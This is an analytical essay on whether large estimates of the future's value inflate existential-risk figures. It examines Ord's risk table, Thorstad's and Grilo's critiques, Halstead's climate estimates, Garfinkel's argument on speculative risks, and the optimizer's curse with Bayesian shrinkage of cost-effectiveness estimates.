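# Do speculative estimates of long-run value inflate estimates of existential risk?

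## How long-run cost-effectiveness estimates use a risk figure

Existential risk is the probability of an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Extinction risk, the probability that no humans survive, is narrower. To work out how much good a donation does, some analysts estimate one of these risks, then multiply a small reduction in it by the value of the whole long-term future. The results are enormous. Critics, chiefly the philosopher David Thorstad and the researcher Vasco Grilo, object that such estimates are hard to check and that the risk figures in them are too high. They suspect that the size of the stakes, which should have no bearing on how likely a disaster is, leads analysts to raise their probability estimates.

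Risk figures matter to donors. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that early work on detecting asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of fourteen cents each, which few other causes could match. Governments use risk figures too. The British government's 2006 review of the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1 per cent annual chance of human extinction when deciding how much to discount the future. Nick Bostrom (2013) notes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that this compounds to about 9.5 per cent over a century. Stern (2023) reports in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* that Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician, mentioned the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 6 in a speech. By the autumn of 2026 such figures had a mass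 audience. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the stir after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent.

The title of Stern's article refers to extinction, but Ord's 1 in 6 covers much more than that. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists examples that people would survive: a nuclear war after which an advanced civilisation is never rebuilt, a permanent world dictatorship, and a change of climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. These catastrophes are comparable to extinction because of the loss over the centuries that follow. That loss matters most to people who accept longtermism, the view that effects on the long-term future should weigh heavily, or most, in what we do now.

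### The multiplication

The basic formula has two factors:

**good done per dollar = fall in risk per dollar × value of the future**

Grilo has worked it through with figures he collected from other people. For the fall in risk he takes 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar. This is the median of several funding "bars", a bar being the smallest reduction in existential risk that someone thinks a dollar ought to buy, so it is a threshold for making grants and nobody measured it. At that rate, a fall of one-hundredth of a percentage point costs about $460 million. For the value of the future he takes 1.40 × 10⁵² human lives. Then:

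2.17 × 10⁻¹³ × 1.40 × 10⁵² = 3.04 × 10³⁹ lives per dollar

Newberry (2021) estimates in *How many lives does the future hold?* that about 100 billion people have ever lived. On that figure, a single dollar would do as much good as saving every one of them about 3 × 10²⁸ times. If only the roughly 8 billion people alive today are counted, the same dollar would save 0.0017 of a life, or one life for roughly $580.

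Grilo presents the large estimate as the result of a calculation he rejects. He objects to multiplying the reduction in extinction risk by the expected value of the future, because this assumes that the small probability taken from extinction is spread over all other possible futures, including the astronomically good ones. He thinks it mostly goes to futures only slightly better than extinction, such as one in which humanity dies out a little later.

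The level of risk isn't in the formula itself, but it often enters through the first factor, when an analyst guesses what share of a danger some programme could remove. Suppose that $3 billion of work would remove one-hundredth of the existential risk from AI. If that risk is 1 in 10, the work lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, or 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, which is close to Grilo's bar. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the reduction per dollar is a hundred times smaller. Overstating the risk by some factor therefore overstates the result by the same factor.

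The probability of catastrophe in these calculations doesn't depend on the value assigned to the future, so an analyst can raise that value from 10¹⁶ lives to 10⁵² without changing the probability. If estimates of long-run value do inflate estimates of risk, they must do so by influencing which dangers the people estimating risk choose to study, which figures they repeat, and how much evidence they require before giving a number.

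### Where the large number comes from

Estimates of the size of the future usually come from Bostrom. His most modest one assumes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that a billion people can live on it at any one time, which gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. If biological humans settle other planets, he gets at least 10³⁴ years of life. If future minds run on computers, the figure rises to 10⁵⁴ subjective years, or 10⁵² lives. The last figure uses a futurist's estimate that computers powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. Bostrom assumes that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star supports 10²⁵ minds, for an average of five billion years.

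Grilo reaches nearly the same figure, 1.40 × 10⁵², by a different method. He takes a low figure of 10²³ lives and a high one of 10⁵⁴ from Newberry's report, assigns equal probability to each order of magnitude (factor of ten) between them, and computes the average. The result depends almost entirely on the high figure. Raising the low figure a millionfold increases the result by about a quarter, while cutting the high figure by a factor of ten reduces it almost tenfold. The high figure assumes that digital people use all the resources humanity could ever reach.

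With numbers like these, very small changes in risk look very valuable. Bostrom calculates that reducing risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth at least 10⁸ lives even on the Earth-only figure. He then gives the 10⁵² figure a 1 per cent chance of being right and writes that lowering risk by only 10⁻²⁰ would do 10¹¹ times as much good as saving a billion people. Grilo noticed that the stated inputs give 10²¹ times as much, not 10¹¹. The published figure is therefore too low by ten orders of magnitude, but Bostrom's conclusion still holds. Few calculations could contain an error that large without changing the conclusion, which helps explain why people who accept the value term can worry less about the precision of the risk term.

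Bostrom also writes that perhaps the strongest reason for judging total existential risk "significant" is the extreme magnitude of the values at stake. He seems to mean that even a small chance of losing so much matters in practice, and his next sentence supports this reading. But someone reading quickly could take the size of the stakes as evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, which would be a mistake.

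### Ord's table

The best-known risk figures are Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, published in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (systems whose aims conflict with human values) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks (lasting dystopia, nanotechnology and others) | 1 in 50 |
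| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural risks, such as asteroids | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

Ord did not make all of these in the same way. For natural risks he had a track record. Humanity has come through about 2,000 centuries, as he explained in an interview, AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Had the natural risk of extinction been 1 in 100 per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion. At 1 in 1,000 it would have been 14 per cent, and at 1 in 10,000 it would have been 82 per cent. The record more or less excludes the first, counts somewhat against the second and has no quarrel with the third. (Bostrom adds a caution: only survivors are around to look at the record, and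 this weakens it to some extent.)

Human-made risks have no such record, so Ord relied on judgement informed by the available science. He kept the nuclear figure low partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with present arsenals to human extinction. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 1 in 5 if AI matching human abilities across the board arrives this century, so his overall figure of 1 in 10 implies roughly even odds that it does. In the caption to his table, he warns that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower" and asks readers to trust only the order of magnitude. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found even that surprisingly confident and could not tell which kinds of AI disaster the AI row includes. It may or may not include deliberate misuse of an obedient system, for example.

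The bottom five rows, from nuclear war down, add up to about a third of one per cent. The other four add up to almost 19 per cent, though their combined risk is slightly lower because only one catastrophe of this kind can happen first. So nearly all of the 1 in 6 comes from the rows with the least evidence, and one of those rows is for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

In a talk four years later, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord (2024) calls these figures best guesses, mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and gives no new ones because none had changed enough. He says climate risk has fallen, partly because the world is well below the worst emissions path. Climate scientists have also narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme outcomes less likely. He says nuclear risk has risen after Russia's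 invasion of Ukraine, with arms control failing and a major funder gone. For pandemics and AI, he found large changes in both directions. In a later podcast interview with The Generalist, his estimate of the total risk this century was still roughly one in six.

### Three claims that come apart

A critic who calls these estimates "inflated" may mean that the probability, the value of the future, or the cost-effectiveness is too high. People in the debate often conflate these three claims, but evidence for one can have no bearing on the others.

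The cost-effectiveness of the imaginary $3 billion programme can change enormously while the risk from AI stays at 1 in 10. With a future of 10⁵² lives, the programme saves 3.3 × 10³⁹ lives per dollar. With Bostrom's Earth-only future of 10¹⁶ lives, it saves 3,300, which is 36 orders of magnitude fewer. If the programme does not work, its cost-effectiveness is zero, but the risk is still 1 in 10. Someone can therefore accept every estimate in Ord's table and still think the usual claims about value per dollar are wildly exaggerated.

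Thorstad's best-known arguments largely concern the value of reducing existential risk rather than the size of the risk. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* argues that other authors overestimate this value by many orders of magnitude. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) goes further and argues that high estimates of risk tend to weaken the case for mitigation, roughly because a species in constant danger has less of a future to save. Even if he is right about all of this, Ord's risk estimate of 1 in 6 could still be correct. Showing that such probabilities are inflated takes separate evidence about them. It is safer to infer that an inflated risk figure inflates a cost-effectiveness estimate. Where the estimate is proportional to the risk figure, a figure ten times too high makes the estimate ten times too high, other things being equal.

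### What makes a risk figure hard to check

That evidence is scarce. The most basic reason is that there are no past cases. An insurer can count house fires, and an astronomer can at least count craters and near misses, but nobody has a record of how many civilisations built advanced AI and survived.

Outcomes are unlikely to settle the matter either. Harford describes the normal way to test forecasters as tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting, which is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of everyone. Someone who puts the risk this century at 1 in 6 gives humanity an 83 per cent chance of surviving it, while someone who says 1 in 1,000 gives it 99.9 per cent, so a century of survival would shift the odds between the two estimates by a factor of only 1.2. Forecasters can instead be scored on smaller disasters or unrelated questions,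 and skill at those may carry over to existential risk.

The risk figures in these estimates rest on judgement. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had looked into the matter typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and added that such estimates "rely heavily on subjective judgment". AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) argues that these numbers look like other quantitative forecasts, and policymakers may treat them that way, but no validated method produced them. Judgements also differ widely. In one survey that titotal cites in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. These answers cannot all be close to the truth, and the survey does not show which are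 badly wrong.

Risk estimates for weapons and pathogens sometimes also depend on secret information. A biologist who knows how someone might build a far worse virus has good reason not to publish the details, so outsiders can only trust the estimate or ignore it.

Risk estimates are easier to check for some hazards than for others. Ord could revise his view of climate change because scientists had measured something that bears on it, even though nobody can observe the final probability. Unforeseen risks offer nothing to measure. Thorstad and Grilo hold that estimates of hard-to-check risks tend to be too high and should usually be lowered. Bostrom and Ord, among others, hold that errors occur in both directions and that such risks may be understated, since the analysis that makes a danger look tiny may itself be mistaken. Others would leave long-run value out of the decision, arguing that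 standard cost-benefit analysis, which mainly counts benefits to people alive now, already justifies spending much more on prevention.

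## The case that hard-to-check risks are overestimated

Thorstad makes this case in "Exaggerating the risks", a series on his blog Reflective Altruism that examines estimates for climate change, AI and engineered pandemics. He concludes that estimates of existential risk can be too high by orders of magnitude, and that the evidence behind them is sometimes very slim. He also argues that when a danger turns out smaller than people feared, they tend to shift their attention to another danger, or another part of the same one, that is harder to study. He calls this regression to the inscrutable.

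He explained his reasoning to Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast. As an argument it goes roughly like this:

1. Human extinction is very unlikely to begin with. Many species last for millions of years, and humans are numerous, spread out and able to plan. Anyone who gives a figure like 1 in 6 needs strong evidence.
2. When researchers examined the dangers they could examine, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, they found no likely route to extinction.
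3. The large figures that remain are for dangers such as future AI and biotechnology, about which there is little evidence either way.
4. Similar claims failed when people could check them, so the unchecked ones deserve less belief too.

Thorstad accepts that if existential risk is high, most of it must come from the exotic sources, but he disputes that it is high. When pressed for his own estimate, he said he would go a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's, or roughly 1 in 600.

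The argument depends heavily on its first premise. By an "extraordinary" claim he means an implausible one, and he acknowledges that the case for calling a claim implausible rests mostly on priors, the probabilities people hold before they look at the particular evidence. He does offer some base rates. For example, he can name only one mammal species that a pandemic has wiped out, a rat that lived on a single island.

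Grilo describes regression to the inscrutable in three steps, using nuclear war as his example. People first argue that the risk is high because of its better-understood effects, in this case the famine that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked out sunlight. Someone then studies those effects and finds that they would be very unlikely to kill everybody. Discussion then moves to effects that nobody knows how to study, such as how a war would change the values that people later build into powerful AI. Concern has shifted between dangers in much the same way, moving to AI and engineered pathogens as climate change and nuclear war came to look survivable. Thorstad compares this to the boy who cried wolf, questioning whether the earlier dangers were as great as claimed.

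Moving to a new argument is a fault only if people stay just as confident after losing the old one, and that is hard to establish. For example, Ord's estimate of total risk has stayed at roughly 1 in 6 although he now thinks climate risk has fallen. But climate change contributed just 1 in 1,000, so even cutting it to zero would have lowered the total by about a tenth of a percentage point.

### Climate change as a test

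Climate change is the best test of the second premise because scientists have studied it heavily. John Halstead, who researched the subject for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, wrote more than 400 pages on it and estimated the existential risk at about a hundredth of Ord's 1 in 1,000.

He considered in turn how much carbon people will burn, how much that will warm the planet, and how much damage the warming will do. Under the policies in force when he wrote, in 2022, the most likely warming was about 2.7°C. He put the chance of 4°C at around 5 per cent and the chance of 6°C, which had once looked higher than 1 in 10, at well below 1 per cent. If people burned all the fossil fuel they could recover, he expected about 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. That would be dreadful, but the Earth has been more than 17°C hotter than today several times without runaway heating that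 killed all life. Models suggest that a runaway greenhouse would need carbon dioxide above 3,000 parts per million at the very least, which he considered out of reach when the level was about 415.

Halstead then built several models of direct extinction risk and struggled to get the estimate above 1 in 100,000, over all time. Indirect routes worried him more. Failed harvests could cause civil wars, which could draw in neighbouring states and lead to a war between great powers. His best guess for the risk of existential catastrophe by indirect routes was on the order of 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000.

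That upper figure matches Ord's, so the claim of a hundredfold error depends on preferring Halstead's best guess to Ord's. Halstead's estimate of the indirect risk is rough. He says that nobody can reliably quantify the risk of a great-power war caused by climate change, and warns that models like his can give a false sense of precision. Even so, someone who had to pick one figure would have good reason to pick Halstead's, because he shows his working at each stage, while Ord's figure was a judgement.

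When Halstead posted a summary on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, some commenters complained that it left out what they saw as the most important part, cascading and systemic risks. Cascading risks are those where one failure sets off the next, and systemic risks arise because food, finance and government depend on one another. The commenters listed peer-reviewed papers on both that he had not discussed. Halstead answered that he had read the papers and addressed the substance of their claims, that every effect must be either direct or indirect and he had covered both, and that he did not believe societies were so sensitive to mild changes in climate. One critic replied that a set of categories can cover everything and still be a poor way to study it. This criticism does apply to Halstead's numbers, because his model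 of indirect risk is built around great-power war, and a collapse with another cause would barely affect its results. Another commenter made the same complaint about economic models of climate damage, but added that leaving collapse out of a model is no reason to think collapse likely.

Grilo uses asteroids and comets as a further test because their risk estimates are arguably the most robust. Ord put the existential risk from them at one in a million over a century. In 2022, Jean-Marc Salotti estimated the extinction risk at about 2 in a trillion, some 455,000 times lower. Most of the gap arises because they counted different things. Salotti's figure covers only comets more than 100 km across that arrive with less than five years' warning, while the object that killed off the dinosaurs was 10 to 15 km wide. An impact of that size might permanently wreck civilisation without killing everyone,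 which only Ord's figure would count. But by the numbers in Ord's own book, the chance that anything wider than 10 km hits the Earth this century is only about 1 in 75 million. Nearly all of his one in a million must therefore come from smaller objects, and that does look high for objects of that size.

There is decent evidence that Ord's figures for some well-studied risks were too high, perhaps by a factor of a hundred or more. It is less clear what this implies for AI or engineered pandemics. Halstead did not think the lesson carried over, and the same report calls the risks from AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war "much higher than commonly recognised".

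### Whether one false alarm discredits the next

In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel observes, like Thorstad, that people worry more about dangers that are harder to analyse. His explanation differs from Thorstad's, because he thinks this would happen even if everyone reasoned well.

Garfinkel illustrates this with two slot machines. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being a machine that always pays out and a 90 per cent chance of being one that never does, and the player can't see the result of pulling the lever. The first machine has a model number, so the player rings the manufacturer and probably learns that it is a dud. If so, the player should now prefer the second machine, which has no markings and so still has a 10 per cent chance of paying out, only because it couldn't be checked. Garfinkel thinks people are in a similar position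 with climate change and AI. They would probably worry less about AI if they could see the risk more clearly, but they can't, so there is still a small chance that it is enormous.

On this account, we should expect a run of false alarms. Suppose that six dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of being a major threat, and that researchers can study five of them. The chance that all five turn out to be minor is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. This is the most likely result even when the initial estimates are exactly right, and it gives no reason to change the estimate for the sixth danger.

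That holds only if the six figures are independent, and Thorstad can reply that they aren't, because the same community produced them by similar reasoning. The size of the effect depends on how bold the earlier claims were. Suppose the people raising alarms are equally likely to be good at it, so that 1 alarm in 10 is real, or bad at it, so that 1 in 1,000 is. Five false alarms then lower the chance that the sixth is real from about 5 per cent to just under 4. If people who are good at it were instead right half the time, the same five false alarms would lower the chance from 25 per cent to less than 2.

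Ord's climate estimate was much less bold. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 already thinks the catastrophe almost certainly won't happen, so a revision to 1 in 100,000 shows only that he guesses badly about very small probabilities. Thorstad's better example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI. As Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert, Yudkowsky once feared self-replicating nanobots so much that he saw superhuman AI as the only way out and founded an institute to build it. He now thinks such AI will kill everyone unless people stop it. That confident failure should count against his later predictions, but it has little bearing on Ord's.

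Pierson pointed out that effective altruists were worried about pandemics before Covid-19 and about AI long before most people took an interest. Before bringing up Yudkowsky, Thorstad replied that they had warned of pandemics and AI that would end civilisation, and neither has happened. He is right that Covid-19 doesn't confirm a forecast of extinction, but a few years without extinction don't refute one either if it was 1 in 30 for the whole century.

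Readers of Garfinkel's post also argued about the 10 per cent starting figure. One thought that at least 99 in 100 of the things that make a person say "maybe that could be a huge threat" would come to nothing, so a sensible starting figure was about 2 per cent or lower. Garfinkel said he meant only the most plausible handful of dangers, and that for something like the collapse of honeybee populations he too would start below 1 per cent. Another reader said that for any technology more powerful than humans, 50 per cent might not be unreasonable. None of them had a way to settle the disagreement. As Garfinkel points out, when evidence is weak, people's estimates stay close to their priors, so two careful people with different priors can look at the same arguments about AI and still reach very different estimates. This is a problem for Thorstad's first premise as well as for his opponents.

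### The preface paradox

Gibert put the problem to Thorstad as a puzzle from philosophy. An author has checked and believes every sentence in her book, yet writes in the preface that the book is sure to contain a mistake. If the book has fifty sentences and she confirms that forty-nine are true, should she now suspect the fiftieth?

Thorstad considered someone who has checked forty-nine of the fifty claims in a book and found them all true. If she has separate evidence that one of the fifty is false, she should strongly suspect the last one. Otherwise, the book is probably fine. He said existential risk works the same way. Someone who starts out certain that risk this century is high, and then rules out the causes that can be studied, is right to attribute that risk to the causes that can't. But he and Gibert agreed that nobody has independent evidence that the total is high. People have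 only a list of particular dangers, so ruling one out should lower their estimate of the total.

If ten dangers each had an independent 2 per cent chance of ending humanity, the total risk would be about 18 per cent. If nine turned out to pose no such risk, the total would fall to 2 per cent, with no change to the estimate for the tenth. Thorstad would lower that estimate too, because he takes repeated mistakes as a sign of more to come. He reasons similarly about the value of the future, where he has found several errors in other people's calculations and so expects the calculations to contain more.

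A commenter on the effective altruism forum objected that Thorstad was probably not searching as hard for errors that make estimates of the future population too low as for errors that make them too high. The objection applies just as well to estimates of risk. Thorstad's series "Exaggerating the risks" is unlikely to turn up many risks that people have understated. Even if the exaggerations it identifies are real, they don't show whether risk estimates are too high on average.

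A fairer test would be to choose a batch of estimates without regard to which way they might be wrong, then see how they changed under study. Thorstad and Grilo offer cases they picked themselves, along with Grilo's impression that best guesses usually go down. Those guesses might go down anyway because of statistical effects such as the optimizer's curse, in which whatever has the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. Some revisions also go up; Ord, for example, thought nuclear risk had risen by 2024.

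### What might push the figures up

The critics would not need a balanced sample if they could identify a mechanism that reliably pushes estimates upwards. Four candidates have come up in the debate. Nobody has shown that any of them raised a particular published figure, but some are better supported than others.

The best-documented reason to think these risks are overestimated is the lack of feedback. Surviving the century would barely count against an estimate that the risk of existential catastrophe in that time was 1 in 6, so people who overstate the risk are unlikely to learn that they did. Groups that work on the problem also get little feedback. Garfinkel observes that the Centre for Effective Altruism finds it much harder to tell whether it is on the right track than the video-call company Zoom does. The centre can count the new connections people report making at its conferences,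 but not the good that comes of them. Thorstad adds that forecasters have shown skill on questions that resolve within about two years, but that nobody has shown that this skill extends to predicting the fate of humanity.

All of this explains why errors survive, but not why they should be overestimates. Thorstad's best suggestion is that noise raises the average estimate when the true risk is close to zero, because forecasters can guess far too high but only slightly too low. If nine forecasters say one in a million and a tenth forecaster says 1 in 10, their average is about 1 in 100. This effect is real and should make people wary of averages, but it doesn't raise the median in the same way. The median, or middle answer, in this example is still one in a million.

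Another proposal is that very large stakes remove the reason to correct a bad risk estimate. Assuming Bostrom's Earth-only future and a 1 in 10 risk from AI, the imaginary $3 billion AI programme saves 3,300 lives per dollar. If the risk is a thousand times smaller, the programme still saves 3.3 lives per dollar, or one life for about thirty cents. A donor choosing between this programme and an ordinary charity makes the same choice either way, so a thousandfold error can remain in the calculation without weakening anyone's argument for the programme.

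Some people do reason like this in public. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad quotes the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who writes that a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, and that "it hardly matters at all how many credible models entail low stakes". He also quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who assigns a 0.01 per cent chance to there being 10⁵² future people, gets an expected 10⁴⁸, and concludes that lowering existential risk by one part in 10²⁰ would create 10²⁸ extra lives. Chappell has protested that he was explaining how expected value works and that his numbers were only illustrative. In any case, both passages are about how much the future might be worth. They show that both writers see no need to be exact about small probabilities, but not that anyone's estimate of extinction risk went up as a result.

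There is also reason to doubt that the effect is strong. A donor choosing between AI and climate change, rather than between AI and malaria, cares a great deal whether a risk estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, because the value of the future is roughly the same in both cases and cancels out. Effective altruists regularly make that sort of choice, and Halstead wrote his 400 pages to help them make it.

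Selection is the third possible cause of overestimation. People who think that extinction is likely are more likely to make a career of studying it, and funders who share the worry are more likely to pay them. Thorstad traces the interest in existential risk partly to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to remake humanity through technology, and says that people who came from that movement brought many of its concerns with them. Pierson and Gibert report that Open Philanthropy, the main funder in effective altruism, increased its grants on global catastrophic risks by 700 per cent between 2019 and 2022. Doubters have less reason to write about the subject. Thorstad says that when leading journals reject his papers criticising effective altruism, the most common reason is that referees or editors think the views he criticises are too poor to deserve comment. If other sceptical academics agree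 with those referees, they will leave the subject alone, and most published estimates will come from people who take it seriously.

This evidence is circumstantial, and some of it points the other way. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which has ties to effective altruism, employed Thorstad for three years while he wrote against longtermism, and a funder concerned with existential risk paid for one of his papers on AI. In surveys that Pierson mentioned to him, specialists put the risk this century at around 1 in 20, while superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, put it at around 1 in 100. That gap is what we would expect if specialists were selected for their interest in existential risk. But ordinary Americans and Chinese, who were not selected in this way, gave answers from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 7. Thorstad replied that more or less all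 of these people are wrong.

Finally, Grilo suspects that when people don't understand how something would happen, they tend to give it a probability between 1 and 99 per cent. That range feels modest because it covers nearly all of the scale from 0 to 1, but it covers very few of the possible orders of magnitude, since a probability can be one in a million, one in a trillion or lower still. He adds that an extremely low risk of extinction is hard to rule out, whereas a very high one would make it surprising that humanity is still here. An estimate of 3 per cent could therefore sound cautious and still be far too high. His own estimate for extinction from nuclear war is about 6 in a trillion per year.

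As psychology, this is a plausible conjecture. Some people do use smaller numbers; in the survey of AI experts that titotal cites, the answers went as low as 1 in 100 billion. The arithmetic is also a problem, because a person can agree with Grilo that the true risk may well be many orders of magnitude lower and still be right to answer in whole percentage points. Suppose someone has no idea how large a risk is and spreads her belief evenly over every order of magnitude from one in a trillion to certainty. She thinks it as likely as not that the true risk is below one in a million. But her average over all the possibilities, which she should use when deciding how to bet, is 3.6 per cent, because the few high values outweigh all the low ones. If she is sure that the risk is no higher than 1 in 10, the average is still 0.4 per cent. To get down to one in a million, she would need evidence that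 the high values are nearly impossible. For climate change, Halstead was able to find much of that evidence in the history of the Earth's temperature.

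## How choosing the highest estimates makes them too high

The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of several options, errs upwards as often as downwards, and picks the option with the highest estimate. She is more likely to have overrated that option than underrated it, so her estimate of its value will be too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the "optimizer's curse".

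In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it should expect to be disappointed by that much. With ten options, the highest estimate is about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, and with thirty it is about 2 too high.

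Estimates of the value of speculative causes are commonly off by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the highest estimate among three equally good causes will typically be about seven times too high, and the highest among thirty about a hundred times too high.

The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, because the best option then tends to have the highest estimate. It weakens more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their correction (2007) fixes a simulation error that understated the disappointment. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the right option 73 per cent of the time but should still expect a disappointment of 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. The problem more or less disappears only when the values are about three standard deviations apart.

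The optimizer's curse can also affect donors who never write down a number. In *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions*, Coverage Critic (2019) describes someone informally comparing how he feels about several funding opportunities, and points out that this too involves uncertainty and a search for the best option.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related argument in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised people who multiply several rough guesses to get a value per dollar, then donate based on the result because the guesses seem as likely to be too low as too high. Some of them had told GiveWell that charities working to prevent sudden human extinction must be the best, since almost any chance of success would be enough to make them so. Karnofsky objected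 that this method gives a wild guess the same weight as a careful measurement.

He compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, used this intuition in its formula, adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

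The imaginary reviews act as a prior. For charities, Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, to work out the equivalent. If both the prior and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then:

**adjusted estimate = prior mean + (estimate − prior mean) × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)**

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It moves a noisy estimate towards the prior, and the noisier the estimate, the further it moves. Amodei's note for GiveWell illustrates this with men's heights, which he takes to average 69 inches with a standard deviation of 3. Someone measures two men using a method whose errors have a standard deviation of 30 inches, and gets 100 inches for one and 20 for the other. Although the measurements differ by a factor of five, the adjusted heights are 69.3 and 68.5 inches, because measurements this noisy provide almost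 no information about either man.

### The formula in orders of magnitude

Cost-effectiveness varies so widely that it makes more sense to apply the formula to orders of magnitude, as Amodei did. Suppose the prior has a spread of 1, meaning that about two-thirds of programmes are within a factor of ten of the median. Suppose also that one programme's estimate is 4 orders of magnitude above the median, or 10,000 times as good. If the error has a spread of 2, the formula keeps a fifth of that gap, since 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the adjusted estimate is only 0.8 orders of magnitude above the median. If the error has a spread of 0.5, the formula keeps four-fifths and the adjusted estimate is 3.2 orders of magnitude above.

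| Spread of error (orders of magnitude) | Adjusted estimate (orders of magnitude above the median programme) | As a multiple of the median programme | Mean, as a multiple of the median programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | about 1,600 | about 2,700 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 100 | about 380 |
| 2 | 0.8 | about 6 | about 50 |

The adjusted estimates in the second and third columns are medians. A donor who wants to do the most good on average needs the mean, which is higher because the distribution is skewed. A programme ten times better than the adjusted estimate raises the average by far more than one ten times worse lowers it. With an error spread of 2, the mean is about 0.9 orders of magnitude above the median. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Guy Srinivasan pointed out that Amodei's note did not clearly distinguish the mean from the median. Srinivasan redid the calculation and found that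 very noisy estimates still shrank a great deal.

Shrinkage can also change which option looks best. A second programme might look only 100 times as good as the median, but have an estimate with an error spread of 0.5. That estimate shrinks from 2 orders of magnitude to 1.6, with a mean of about 70 times the median. The programme that looked 10,000 times as good, with an error spread of 2, has a lower mean of about 50 times the median. A commenter on the forum thread *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on how the highest estimate can predictably be the wrong one to choose when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Comparisons between existential risk and malaria seem to be such a case, since researchers can count malaria deaths, which makes the malaria estimates more reliable.

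### How much depends on the prior

BeerAdvocate knows its average score from millions of reviews, but nobody has a similar record for programmes against extinction. Karnofsky admits that it isn't clear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and that he can't usefully state his own prior as a number. He prefers to rely on intuition and say so. The choice of prior matters even for beer. Karnofsky recalls that BeerAdvocate seems to have once used more imaginary reviews, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it cut the number.

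David Barry, another commenter, worked through the example of treatment for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, using a published estimate of about $100 per life saved. He assumed the estimate described a charity in the top 5 per cent. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 per cent of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, or about $260 if they span one. The assumed spread therefore changed the answer seventeenfold, even though Barry, as he later noticed, hadn't yet shrunk the $100 estimate itself.

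*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In methods of this kind, the analyst treats the options as members of one population and estimates how much they vary, which helps to set the prior. This works well with hundreds of similar options whose results are known. But an analyst comparing half a dozen dissimilar dangers, none of which has ever killed everyone, has to supply most of the prior.

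A surprising estimate can also be a reason to doubt the prior. Yudkowsky made this point in the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, about Karnofsky's charts, which showed an estimate ten standard deviations above the prior. He thought that anyone who got such a result should notice that something was wrong before averaging the estimate with the prior. Others replied that the charts were only illustrations. In the table's example, if the error spread is 2, an estimate at least 4 orders of magnitude above the median should occur about 1 time in 27, which isn't very surprising. If the spread is 0.5, it should occur about 1 time in 6,000, and the analyst should consider whether good programmes are more common than she assumed.

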